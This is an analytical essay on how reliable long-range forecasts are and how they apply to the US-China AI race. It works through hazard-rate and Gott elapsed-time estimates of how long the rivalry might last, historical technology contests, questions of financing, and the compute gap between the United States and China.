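The two studies scored different forecasts, so the gap between 76% and 14% doesn't measure how much harder it is to predict dates. Measuring that would require scoring the same forecasts both ways. TechCast, a forecasting project, reported better results for dates. It predicted ten years ahead when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and said it was typically off by one to three years. However, TechCast was reporting on its own forecasts, and ten years is at the short end of the horizons considered here.

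A study of mental health care is sometimes cited as evidence that forecasts can be accurate over 30 years. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would occur and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were correct. Someone tossing a coin for each development would do at least as well about one time in 20, so the result is better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

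In War on the Rocks, one of the military study's two authors argues that weapon performance has grown regularly over 700 years and that planners should rely on such trends. But a trend that looks smooth over seven centuries can still be a decade or two wrong about a particular weapon, which matters a great deal to the people deciding when to buy it. *Futurism's Track Record* reports its author's impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists judge fairly well what will become feasible but often expect it too soon, and that they predict the long-term social consequences badly. This impression is not based on a count, but it fits the studies.

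### Two readings of the futurists

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky defends long-range prediction against the objection that past futurists predicted badly. He had a stake in the answer because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The consultancy Arb Research collected about a third of their non-fiction and hired people to score the predictions in it.

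Among predictions looking at least 30 years ahead, 44% of Asimov's were correct, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. These figures exclude ambiguous cases and near misses, and counting those as wrong lowers the rates to 35%, 40% and 28%. Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by estimating how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Asimov was right on 10 of 21 difficult predictions, Clarke on 14 of 24 and Heinlein on 1 of 17. Karnofsky was particularly impressed that Asimov, writing in 1964 about 2014, expected people to use telephone screens to study documents and photographs.

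Most of these predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The hit rates therefore mainly measure how well the writers predicted what would happen, and much less how well they predicted when. Only 18 of the predictions with a clear verdict were difficult, purely technical and dated. Eleven of those were correct, but a sample of 18 is too small to show much about any of the three writers.

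Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion in the 2022 essay *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions as written. Patrick Dixon was right about 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others made predictions too vague or too far ahead to score.

Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on how his predictions are scored. An admiring article credited him with 86% accuracy on a list of 147 predictions, counting 12 that were off by a year or two as "essentially correct". Luu scored the same list and got 7%. Karnofsky relied on two other assessments, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Among those for 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Among those for 2019, the false and weakly false predictions outnumbered the others by almost three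 to one. Karnofsky rates this record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that a weakly true prediction is false as written.

Luu then looked at people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge was right about half the time, on predictions that mostly looked five to ten years ahead, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. Luu attributes Yegge's success to deep knowledge of his field, and Caplan's to betting against other people's unlikely claims. But Luu picked these people from memory because they had done well, and acknowledges that this may bias the comparison. Experts who predicted badly had little chance of being included, so the comparison can't show that expertise was the reason for their success.

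Much of the disagreement between Karnofsky and Luu is about what a forecast is for. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make surprising predictions that come true often enough to deserve attention, and a hit rate of 40 or 50% is good enough for that, while Luu asks whether a reader can rely on the predictions. A government deciding which developments to prepare for could reasonably use Karnofsky's standard, but a company that has to order power stations for a particular year needs something closer to Luu's.

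Luu blames many of the failures on too much trust in exponential growth. Around 2000, futurists were still using Moore's law to predict ever faster computers, although Luu recalls that undergraduate courses already taught that the trend was facing serious difficulties. Albright, by contrast, thought that steady trends had made computing easier to predict. They can both be right, because some predictions depend much less on the exact growth rate than others. Businesses would have widely adopted computers under a large range of growth rates, but predicting how fast computers will be in a certain year requires nearly the right rate.

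A forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would become cheaper, but he wrongly inferred that households would have many of them. Someone who correctly predicts the price of compute in 2050 could similarly be wrong about how companies and governments will use it.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

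In 2015 Tetlock, then a sceptic, wrote with Dan Gardner that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and some lucky hits. He had already collected longer-range forecasts, but most had not yet come due. In 2023 Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Unlike most older forecasts, these had precise questions, stated probabilities and a baseline.

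Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change because a region seceded or because states fought over or renegotiated territory. Participants counted as experts if they had worked or published on the subject. Four of the 13 in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were experts on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 34 were experts on borders.

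The researchers chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They also left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was obvious. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 questions on nuclear weapons (12%) and 9 of the 40 on borders (23%).

The table shows the Brier scores. The base-rate rule gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries in which the event happened. No forecaster could have known that share in advance, so the rule is a demanding baseline.

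| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: non-experts | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

The scores are low mainly because the events were rare. Someone who gave every country a zero chance of going nuclear would have scored 0.08 on average. Comparing the forecasts with the base rate is more informative. At 25 years, the nuclear experts had about half the error of the base-rate rule. The border forecasters clearly beat that rule at five and ten years, but only narrowly at 25.

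Experts on nuclear weapons outperformed non-experts mostly because they were better at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. In forecasts over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not. For non-experts, the figures were 52% and 13%. The experts raised fewer false alarms, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate the danger because doing so makes their field look important. When experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Experts on borders had no such advantage. They gave an average probability of 37% to the borders that changed within 25 years, and non-experts gave 41%.

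Error grew by 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons, which makes the growth on borders 2.5 times as fast. Because those figures are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7. The faster growth probably isn't due to borders changing more often, since the error of the base-rate rule rose by 0.08 between 5 and 25 years in both cases.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists understand the engineering needed to build a bomb well, whereas researchers know much less about what makes borders move. They think someone might reproduce most of the experts' judgements by asking only whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels that its existence is under threat, and whether reassurance or pressure could make it stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North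 Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan carried out nuclear tests the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

### How much the 25-year study can support

The study has few participants and even fewer events. All five positive answers on nuclear weapons come from three countries, because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. Ethiopia appears in three of the nine border changes, and Russia and Serbia in two each. The statistical tests treat each country at each horizon as a separate case, which gives 126 cases for nuclear weapons. Since the same few countries recur, the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

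The answer scale was also too coarse. Participants could choose only multiples of 10%, and the instructions told them to round down to zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. This makes little difference to the Brier score, but the answers don't show whether a forecaster thought an event was almost impossible or gave it a 4% chance, which matters a lot for rare events with large consequences. Participants also had only about a minute per country, which probably made both experts and non-experts less accurate.

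Tetlock and colleagues admit that they biased their test by asking easy questions about a calm period. They also tested how much the results depended on chance. If Iran had built a nuclear bomb by 2008, the nuclear experts' advantage would have been slightly larger. The forecasts of nuclear war are more worrying, because a single event would have reversed the ranking. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 5% to the use of nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and the other participants gave 13%. No such war happened, so the experts scored better, at 0.01 compared with 0.06 over the 10- and 25-year questions together. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73. We can't tell from the actual outcome how close such a war came to happening.

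In both subjects, the average of many forecasts was more accurate than most individual forecasters, and its advantage was largest for forecasts 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues think that at that range forecasters differ mostly because of random error, which averaging removes. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as assuming that an existing rivalry will continue.

### Which parts of an AI forecast resemble the predictable cases

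None of these studies covers competition in AI, so we can only apply them to it by inference. The safest long-range forecast is probably that computing will become cheaper and organisations will use much more of it. Forecasts about information technology were the most accurate in both Albright's study and the military one, and this forecast does not depend on an exact growth rate. Even with flat spending, the low end of the calculated range is about 130-fold growth between 2028 and 2050.

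Forecasting whether a country will be able to make the most advanced AI chips without foreign equipment is in some ways like forecasting nuclear proliferation. Only a few countries are candidates, the engineering is difficult, and the factories take years to build and are hard to hide, so specialists may predict this better than other people. But a nuclear test is a fixed threshold, while the most advanced chip of 2026 will be ordinary by 2036, so a country could master today's technology and still be just as far behind.

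Forecasts of when spending will peak, or of how large the biggest computing cluster will be in 2040, are tied to specific dates, and such forecasts have mostly failed beyond ten years. Spending and cluster size also depend on the decisions of a few companies, and the technology studies offer little guidance on those decisions.

The political side of the race looks most like the border questions. Whether the United States and China still treat each other as rivals in 2050, keep their export controls or reach an agreement depends on how several governments respond to one another. Expertise gave no advantage on the border questions, and forecasters barely beat the base rate at 25 years. Forecasts of AI politics are probably less reliable still. The border study had 40 cases for calculating a base rate, but there is only one US-China rivalry over AI. Tetlock and colleagues also chose events that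 rarely happen, while the lead in AI models can change within months.

AI's effect on a country's power may be even harder to predict. Connable (2026), in *Betting on blue*, considers the data behind forecasts of land warfare inadequate, even though land wars are common and have a long history. It is therefore safer to predict that armies will have a certain AI system by 2045 than to predict that the system will give its owner a decisive advantage. Unforeseen technologies add to the difficulty, and the technology studies don't show how often these appear, because the studies scored only predictions that people had made.

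Many forecasts combine several of these claims. For example, a forecaster might predict that by 2040 China will have more AI compute than the United States because it makes its own advanced chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecaster gives an 80% chance that China will be able to make such chips, a 60% chance that, if it can, it will do so early enough to matter by 2040, and a 40% chance that, if both happen, its total compute will overtake that of the United States. The whole prediction then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 19%. An expert on chip manufacturing might have good grounds for the 80%, but the 40% depends largely on how much American companies decide to build in response.

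## Estimating how long a rivalry will last

The AI rivalry between the United States and China is the only one of its kind, so forecasters can't look up how long such rivalries usually last. They can still state their assumptions as a hazard rate, the chance per year that something still going on ends. If the hazard rate h stays the same every year, the chance that the race survives T more years is

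S(T) = (1 − h)^T

If a race has an 8% chance of ending each year (a hazard, h, of 8%), it has a 19% chance of lasting another 20 years. With a hazard of 4%, that chance is 44%. The average time until the race ends is 1/h, or 12.5 years at 8%, but about a third of such races would last longer than that.

### What could end the race

A race could end because the money runs out, one side wins, the sides agree to stop, or governments and investors lose interest. Suppose the yearly chances of these are 3%, 1%, 2% and 2%, which are invented numbers. A race can end only once, so the chances add up to an 8% chance of ending in each year that it is still going. Within 20 years, the race would have ended for lack of money in about 30% of cases, through victory in 10%, by agreement in 20% and from lost interest in 20%. It would still be going in about 19%.

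Removing one cause raises the chance of a long rivalry by less than these shares suggest. If governments guaranteed the funding, the total hazard would fall to 5% and the chance of lasting 20 years would rise to 36%, not 49%, because some of the races that would have run out of money would still end within that time for another reason. The causes also influence each other. For example, a stock market crash could make both governments more willing to negotiate.

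A shortage of money can stop spending from rising without ending the competition between companies. A 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, relayed in Minval Politika's *Глобальный крах бума искусственного интеллекта*, predicts that a crash would drive out the weakest AI companies and strengthen the survivors. The essay cites a 2018 study that found a stock market bubble accompanied each of the most revolutionary innovations of the past two centuries.

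Victory is the most disputed of the four causes. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a writer named Wang who, like Furman, thinks the race has no finish line. Wang also says China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck. If Wang is right, a large American lead could be only one phase of the race, and a forecaster should set the hazard from victory close to zero.

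### Why an uncertain hazard favours long races

Nobody knows the true hazard, and using an average of the plausible values underestimates the chance that a rivalry will last. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard is either 2% or 14% a year, with equal probability. The average hazard is 8%, but the rivalry's chance of lasting 20 years is the average of 0.98²⁰ and 0.86²⁰, which is 36%. That is almost twice the 19% that a known hazard of 8% would give.

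| Years | Hazard of 8% | Hazard of 4% | Either 2% or 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 82% | 69% |
| 10 | 43% | 66% | 52% |
| 20 | 19% | 44% | 36% |
| 24 (2026 to 2050) | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The difference arises because races with a high hazard end early, so most of those still going after 20 years had the low hazard. A forecaster who saw this race survive for 20 years should raise the probability that its hazard is 2% from 50% to 93%, and would then expect a 2.8% chance that it ends in the following year. The estimated hazard falls as the race continues, even though the true hazard stays the same.

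This result assumes the hazard is unknown but constant over time. If the hazard instead jumped at random between 2% and 14% each year, independently of the year before, the chance of lasting 20 years would be 19%, the same as in the 8% column. Forecasters therefore have to decide whether their uncertainty is about what kind of race this is or about conditions that they expect to keep changing.

### Gott's argument from elapsed time

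The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. The method relies on the Copernican principle, the idea that an observer is unlikely to be in a special place. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), Gott used the method to estimate with 95% confidence that the human species will last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total.

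Suppose a race is a years old and will last L years in total. If today is a random moment in its life, the fraction that has passed, a/L, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The race lasts at least another t years if L is at least a + t, which means that a/L is at most a/(a + t). Therefore

chance of lasting another t years = a/(a + t)

The race has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (Gott, 2007) cuts 2.5% off each end of the range for a/L, the age divided by the total length. This puts the future length between 1/39 of the age and 39 times the age with 95% confidence. The table applies these formulas to the AI race in 2026.

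| Start date | Age | Chance of another 20 years | 95% range for the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 41% | 4 months to 546 years |
| 2017, China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | 9 years | 31% | 3 months to 351 years |
| 2022, release of ChatGPT | 4 years | 17% | 5 weeks to 156 years |

The choice of start date changes the answer by more than a factor of two, and Gott's argument does not determine which date to use. The dates in the table mark different events: deep learning took off in 2012, China made AI leadership a national goal in 2017, and the present spending boom followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A forecaster should pick the date that fits the question, such as 2022 for a question about spending.

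Another objection is that the rule ignores everything except age. It gives a 12-year-old dog a 50% chance of reaching 24, which anyone who knows dogs would reject. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, concluded that Gott's proposal contains "a grain of truth" but lacks the universal predictive power he claimed for it. Applied to the AI race, the rule ignores forecasters' knowledge that spending can't triple every year for decades and that leading chip factories take years to build.

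Today may not be a random moment in the race either. People mostly ask how long a race will last when it has become expensive or frightening, which may be shortly before it changes.

Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. *Space Longevity* reported that, with one case still undecided, the 95% range had been right 94.55% of the time. The range was well calibrated, but so wide that it ruled out very little. For a leader four years into office, the prediction could fail only if that leader left within about five weeks, since nobody could stay for another 156 years.

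The rule also follows from the earlier calculation with uncertain hazards. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that every constant hazard is equally likely, and that the hazard acts continuously, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). After the race has survived a years, the probability density of the hazard is a·e^(−ah). Averaging over it gives Gott's formula:

∫₀^∞ a·e^(−ah) × e^(−ht) dh = a/(a + t)

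For a race that began in 2017, this distribution has an average hazard of 1/9, or 11% a year. If the hazard were known to be 11%, the race would have only about a 10% chance of lasting another 20 years, while Gott's formula gives 31%. Expressing the rule in terms of hazards lets a forecaster improve it by replacing the flat starting assumption with evidence from past rivalries.

### What political scientists have counted

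Evidence about how long past rivalries lasted is useful because even the experts in Tetlock's study barely beat the base rate on border changes over 25 years. Political scientists have compiled several lists of rivalries between states, but they define rivalry so differently that the average length in one list is a poor guide to the average in another.

Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz (2000), in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, counted militarised disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. They found 1,166 pairs of states with at least one dispute between 1816 and 1992. They classed 880 pairs as isolated conflicts, with only one or two disputes. Only 63, about 5%, were enduring rivalries, with at least six disputes over at least 20 years. The other 223 fell in between.

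William Thompson (2001), in *Identifying Rivals and Rivalries in World Politics*, counted two states as strategic rivals if their governments regarded each other as competitors, enemies and possible military threats. He found 174 such rivalries between 1816 and 1999. His later lists, compiled with several co-authors, date the rivalry between the United States and China from 1949 to 1972, and again from 1996. Gott's formula gives the current rivalry, now 30 years old, a 60% chance of lasting another 20 years. The gap from 1972 to 1996 shows that a rivalry can resume after it ends.

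D. Scott Bennett dated the end of a rivalry to the point at which the two states settled the issues between them or gave up their claims, and did not assume that a quiet period meant peace. The United States and China are far from that point. Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* reports that their presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, but that no AI treaty or wider technology agreement followed.

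An arms race usually occupies only part of a rivalry. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, looked for arms races within Thompson's rivalries, counting only cases where both states increased their military spending or the size of their forces by at least 8% a year for three years in a row. AI spending in the United States and China is growing much faster than that, but parallel growth doesn't prove that either side is reacting to the other. Companies in both countries might be buying chips because customers want AI. States can also react to a strength their rival doesn't have, as the United States did in the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s.

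For a forecast about AI, Thompson's list is suited to estimating how long the two governments will see each other as rivals. The arms race data are more relevant to how long spending will keep rising. Using the length of rivalries to forecast spending would probably greatly overestimate how long the boom will last.

### How three technology contests ended

The naval race between Britain and Germany began with a German navy law in 1898. In 1906, Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, the first battleship armed only with heavy guns. It made the rest of Britain's battle fleet obsolete, which narrowed Britain's lead and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Talks in 1912 produced no agreement. Germany was already struggling to pay for its ships, and that year it gave priority to its army. Britain kept its lead at sea, but the two countries went to war in 1914.

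The space race between the United States and the Soviet Union began when the Soviet satellite Sputnik reached orbit in 1957. American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, which gave the race an unusually clear winner. NASA's budget had peaked in the mid-1960s, and Congress and the public soon lost interest in further landings. In 1975, American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in orbit.

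Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest of the three to AI. In 1982, the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build parallel computers that could reason with logical rules. The United States and Britain feared that Japan would take over the computer industry, and started programmes of their own. The contest faded because ordinary processors improved so quickly that specialised machines lost their advantage, and because commercial interest in rule-based AI collapsed.

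None of these contests ended through an agreement to stop. Their lengths depend on what counts as the end:

| Contest | Start | Early end date | Late end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval race | 1898 | 1912, Germany gives priority to its army | 1918, Germany is defeated |
| Space race | 1957 | 1969, Moon landing | 1975, joint mission |
| Fifth Generation | 1982 | 1992, main project ends | 1995, follow-up project ends |

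A simple estimate of the hazard is the number of endings divided by the total number of years. The early dates give 3 endings in 36 years, or 8.3% a year, which implies an 18% chance of lasting 20 years. The late dates give 3 in 51, or 5.9% a year, which implies a 30% chance. Three cases are too few to support either estimate well. Even if all such contests had the same constant hazard, the 95% interval for the first estimate would run from 1.7% to 20% a year, and the chance of lasting 20 years would range from about 1% to 71%.

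This estimate also counts only contests that have ended, which makes contests look shorter than they are. The AI race has gone on since 2017 without ending, and those nine years belong in the total. Including them lowers the first estimate to 3 in 45, or 6.7%.

### The contests nobody remembers

A more serious problem, which works in the opposite direction, is that people remember these three contests because they became famous, and contests that fade after two years rarely do. Some of the forgotten ones may have looked just as important when they began. A forecaster assessing the AI race in its second year would have needed a list that included them.

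Contests that are still going also include a disproportionate share of long ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 contests last two years each and 10 last 30 years each. The average length is 4.8 years. But the long contests account for 300 of the 480 contest-years, so a contest observed at a random moment has a 62.5% chance of being one of the long ones. This is partly why Gott's formula predicts a longer future for things that have already lasted a long time.

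Including a minimum length in the definition has an even stronger effect. If rivalries have a constant 8% chance of ending each year, they last 12.5 years on average. Those that pass 20 years, as the definition of an enduring rivalry requires, last 32.5 years on average. A forecaster who studied only these and applied their average to a new rivalry would overestimate its expected length by a factor of 2.6. The AI rivalry might be an enduring one, but a forecaster can't show that it will last by assuming it belongs to that group.

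### Who can pay for a long race

In October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of the University of Oxford and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published an essay in Foreign Affairs about how long the United States and China can sustain their AI race. 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) reports their central claim that the race may be decided by who can finance it, not by who builds AGI first. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) reports that they consider capital the resource most likely to determine how long both AI "empires" last.

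The United States issues the world's main reserve currency, so it can pay for data centres partly with other countries' savings, while China has to rely on domestic savings and a state-directed banking system. The essay compares over $600 billion of planned capital expenditure by large American technology companies in 2026 with a preliminary Chinese plan to spend $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres. The Chinese plan amounts to $59 billion a year, about a tenth of the American figure, but it covers only that state network. Rhodium Group's estimate for 13 listed Chinese companies was $139 billion for 2026.

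Comparisons of private investment are similarly incomplete. Private investors put about 23 times as much into AI in the United States as in China in 2025, according to Zee News, but that figure leaves out most of the money from Chinese government funds. Between 2000 and 2023, those funds invested about 15 times as much in AI companies as private investors in China did in 2025.

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that a great power can afford at most two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare at home. They point out that the United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. On its current path, it would spend twice as much on interest as on defence by about 2036. China's local governments have trillions of dollars in debts that don't appear in their official accounts.

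The essay's main historical example supports only part of this argument. 虎嗅网 reports that Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914 and introduced old-age pensions in the same period. Funding both caused a fierce political conflict, but Britain paid for them and stayed ahead of Germany at sea. The debts that forced it to give up its empire came from two world wars. The example suggests that a rich state can finance a technology race for well over a decade, and that a war is much more likely to exhaust it.

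Andrew Watt, in a comment on Substack, objects that the essay confuses real resources with financial claims. He argues that debt in a currency the state itself issues calls for careful policy but is not "a crushing burden". This is a good reason not to predict how long a rivalry will last from the point at which interest payments overtake defence spending. The argument applies less to the AI companies that pay for most of the American build-out, because they can't issue dollars and lenders can refuse them long before the government has trouble borrowing. Ferguson has since written, in *Jensen Huang and the Great Man Theory of AI*, that powerful forces are already slowing the AI boom.

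The essay also describes four ways in which either side could decline. A challenger could overtake the leader, the leader could exhaust its resources, innovation could stall in one country, or people could rebel at home, as opponents of new data centres have begun to do in Texas and Utah. A forecaster could assign each a separate hazard rate, but the essay gives no probabilities. A decline on one side might also end the close competition while spending continued on the other.

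How long the money lasts depends more on growth rates than on the size of the reserves. In a hypothetical example, a company spends $100 billion on AI in year 1 and earns exactly enough to cover it. Its spending then grows 30% a year, while its earnings grow 15%.

| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Earnings ($ billion) | Total shortfall so far ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 130 | 115 | 15 |
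| 3 | 169 | 132 | 52 |
| 4 | 220 | 152 | 119 |
| 5 | 286 | 175 | 230 |
| 6 | 371 | 201 | 400 |

With $200 billion in reserves and available loans, the company runs out of money during year 5. With twice as much, it lasts until the end of year 6. If it slowed its spending growth to 15% from year 2, it would need no outside money. A rival with twice as much money therefore lasts only a year or so longer if neither company slows its spending growth. Either can stay in the race for much longer by slowing down, provided it believes the other will not use the time to pull ahead.

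## Forecasting the gap between rivals

Any forecast of who will lead the compute race in 2040 starts from today's gap and an assumption about how fast that gap will change. In late 2026 the United States has about seven to nine times China's installed compute, and Nvidia's yearly output of AI compute is about 26 times that of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. But the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months.

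### Installed compute

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. This October 2026 estimate draws on customs records and includes Chinese-made chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the shares at 77% and 12%, or 6.4 to 1. The two counts may not cover the same things, so the difference between them is weak evidence of a trend.

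*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a post for the research organisation Forethought, uses a nine-to-one ratio of American to Chinese compute. Epoch AI's shares give that ratio if China has 8% of the total instead of 10%. Counting chips by owner could also give it, because American companies own data centres abroad. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If other American owners held another 10% and Chinese owners held 9% (both hypothetical figures), the ratio would be nine to one. These calculations make Parrack's number plausible but don't confirm it.

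Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. China would then have had about 2 million H100 equivalents and the United States about 14 million, or 7.2 times as much. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that uncertainty alone would put the ratio between 5 and 9. Epoch AI notes that the ratio also leaves out computing capacity that Chinese customers rent abroad.

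National totals don't show how much compute one project can concentrate. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the US think tank CSIS, estimates that China has enough chips for training runs that use about 100,000 of them, and possibly several times that number. It expects a frontier model in 2030 to need millions. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100 equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million.

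### Chip production

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so in H100 equivalents the figures are 880,000 and 23 million.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output from its supply of memory. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and China makes little of it. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips would use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 would use slower memory, and the remaining half a million would depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

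The gap in installed compute between the United States and China appears to be widening. If 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to the United States, the American stock would grow from about 14 million to 31 million H100 equivalents, not counting Google's own chips. To keep the American stock at 7.2 times its own, China would have to add 2.3 million. Chinese companies would produce about 1.1 million, with Huawei accounting for about 80% of that. Imports and smuggling would have to supply the other 1.2 million, almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to 2025.

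### Months behind

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Using this index, Epoch AI found that American developers had made every leading model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The comparison covers models up to December 2025. In October 2026, Parrack still described the American lead in research as a few months.

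It is hard to tell when one company's model has matched a rival's. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 five months later. The uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max, 139.8 to 153.2, includes o3's score, so Alibaba may or may not have caught up with o3 by then.

Gaps in test scores have narrowed faster. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an October 2026 finding by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year. Rankings can change within weeks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on another index in July, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

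We can also convert the compute ratio into time. If American compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate that Epoch AI measured for newly sold chips, a country with a ninth as much is ln 9 / ln 2.5 = 2.4 years behind. The United States divides its compute among more leading developers, which explains part of the difference between 2.4 years and seven months. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which corresponds to 1.4 years. Copying probably explains some of the remaining difference.

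### The time to parity

Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute. The leader's compute grows by a factor g_L each year and the follower's by g_F. They are level after T years if

g_F^T = R × g_L^T

Taking logarithms gives

T = ln R / ln(g_F / g_L)

If a leader has nine times a follower's compute, and the follower's yearly growth factor is 25% higher than the leader's, the follower catches up in ln 9 / ln 1.25 ≈ 10 years. If the factor is only 10% higher, catching up takes 23 years. The last column of the table shows how many times China's compute the United States would have in 2040, starting from nine times in 2026.

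| Follower's growth factor ÷ leader's | Years to parity from 7.2 to 1 | Years to parity from 9 to 1 | US-China ratio in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | never | never | 18 |
| 1.05 | 40 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 1.10 | 21 | 23 | 2.4 |
| 1.17 | 13 | 14 | 1.0 |
| 1.25 | 9 | 10 | 0.4 |

Whether the disputed ratio is seven or nine changes the date by one to five years. A difference of a few percentage points in relative growth changes it by decades and, around 1.17, determines which country leads in 2040. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster's best guess for relative growth is 1.10, with a standard deviation of about 10%. China then has a 26% chance of leading in 2040. If the best guess is 1.20 with the same uncertainty, the chance is 60%.

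Past data can't show which guess is better, because it can take many decades of data to distinguish growth factors that differ by 10%. Confusing the growth factor with the growth rate adds another error. If the leader grows 2.5-fold a year, a follower with a 10% higher growth factor grows 2.75-fold a year and catches up in 23 years. If the follower instead has a 10% higher growth rate (165% rather than 150%), it grows 2.65-fold a year and takes 38 years to catch up.

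The formula also assumes steady growth, but China currently seems to be falling further behind. Anyone forecasting Chinese leadership in 2040 therefore has to explain what would reverse the trend, and when. If China grew at the same rate as the United States until 2033, it would have to grow 37% faster every year after that to catch up by 2040.

### The inputs that are hardest to foresee

A single decision about export controls can change the gap between rivals more than years of growth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers the effect of the United States selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the sale would raise China's stock from about 2 million H100 equivalents to 5 million. The American stock at the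 end of 2025 would then be about 3 times China's instead of about 7 times. A follower growing 10% faster than the leader would need almost ten years to narrow the gap that much.

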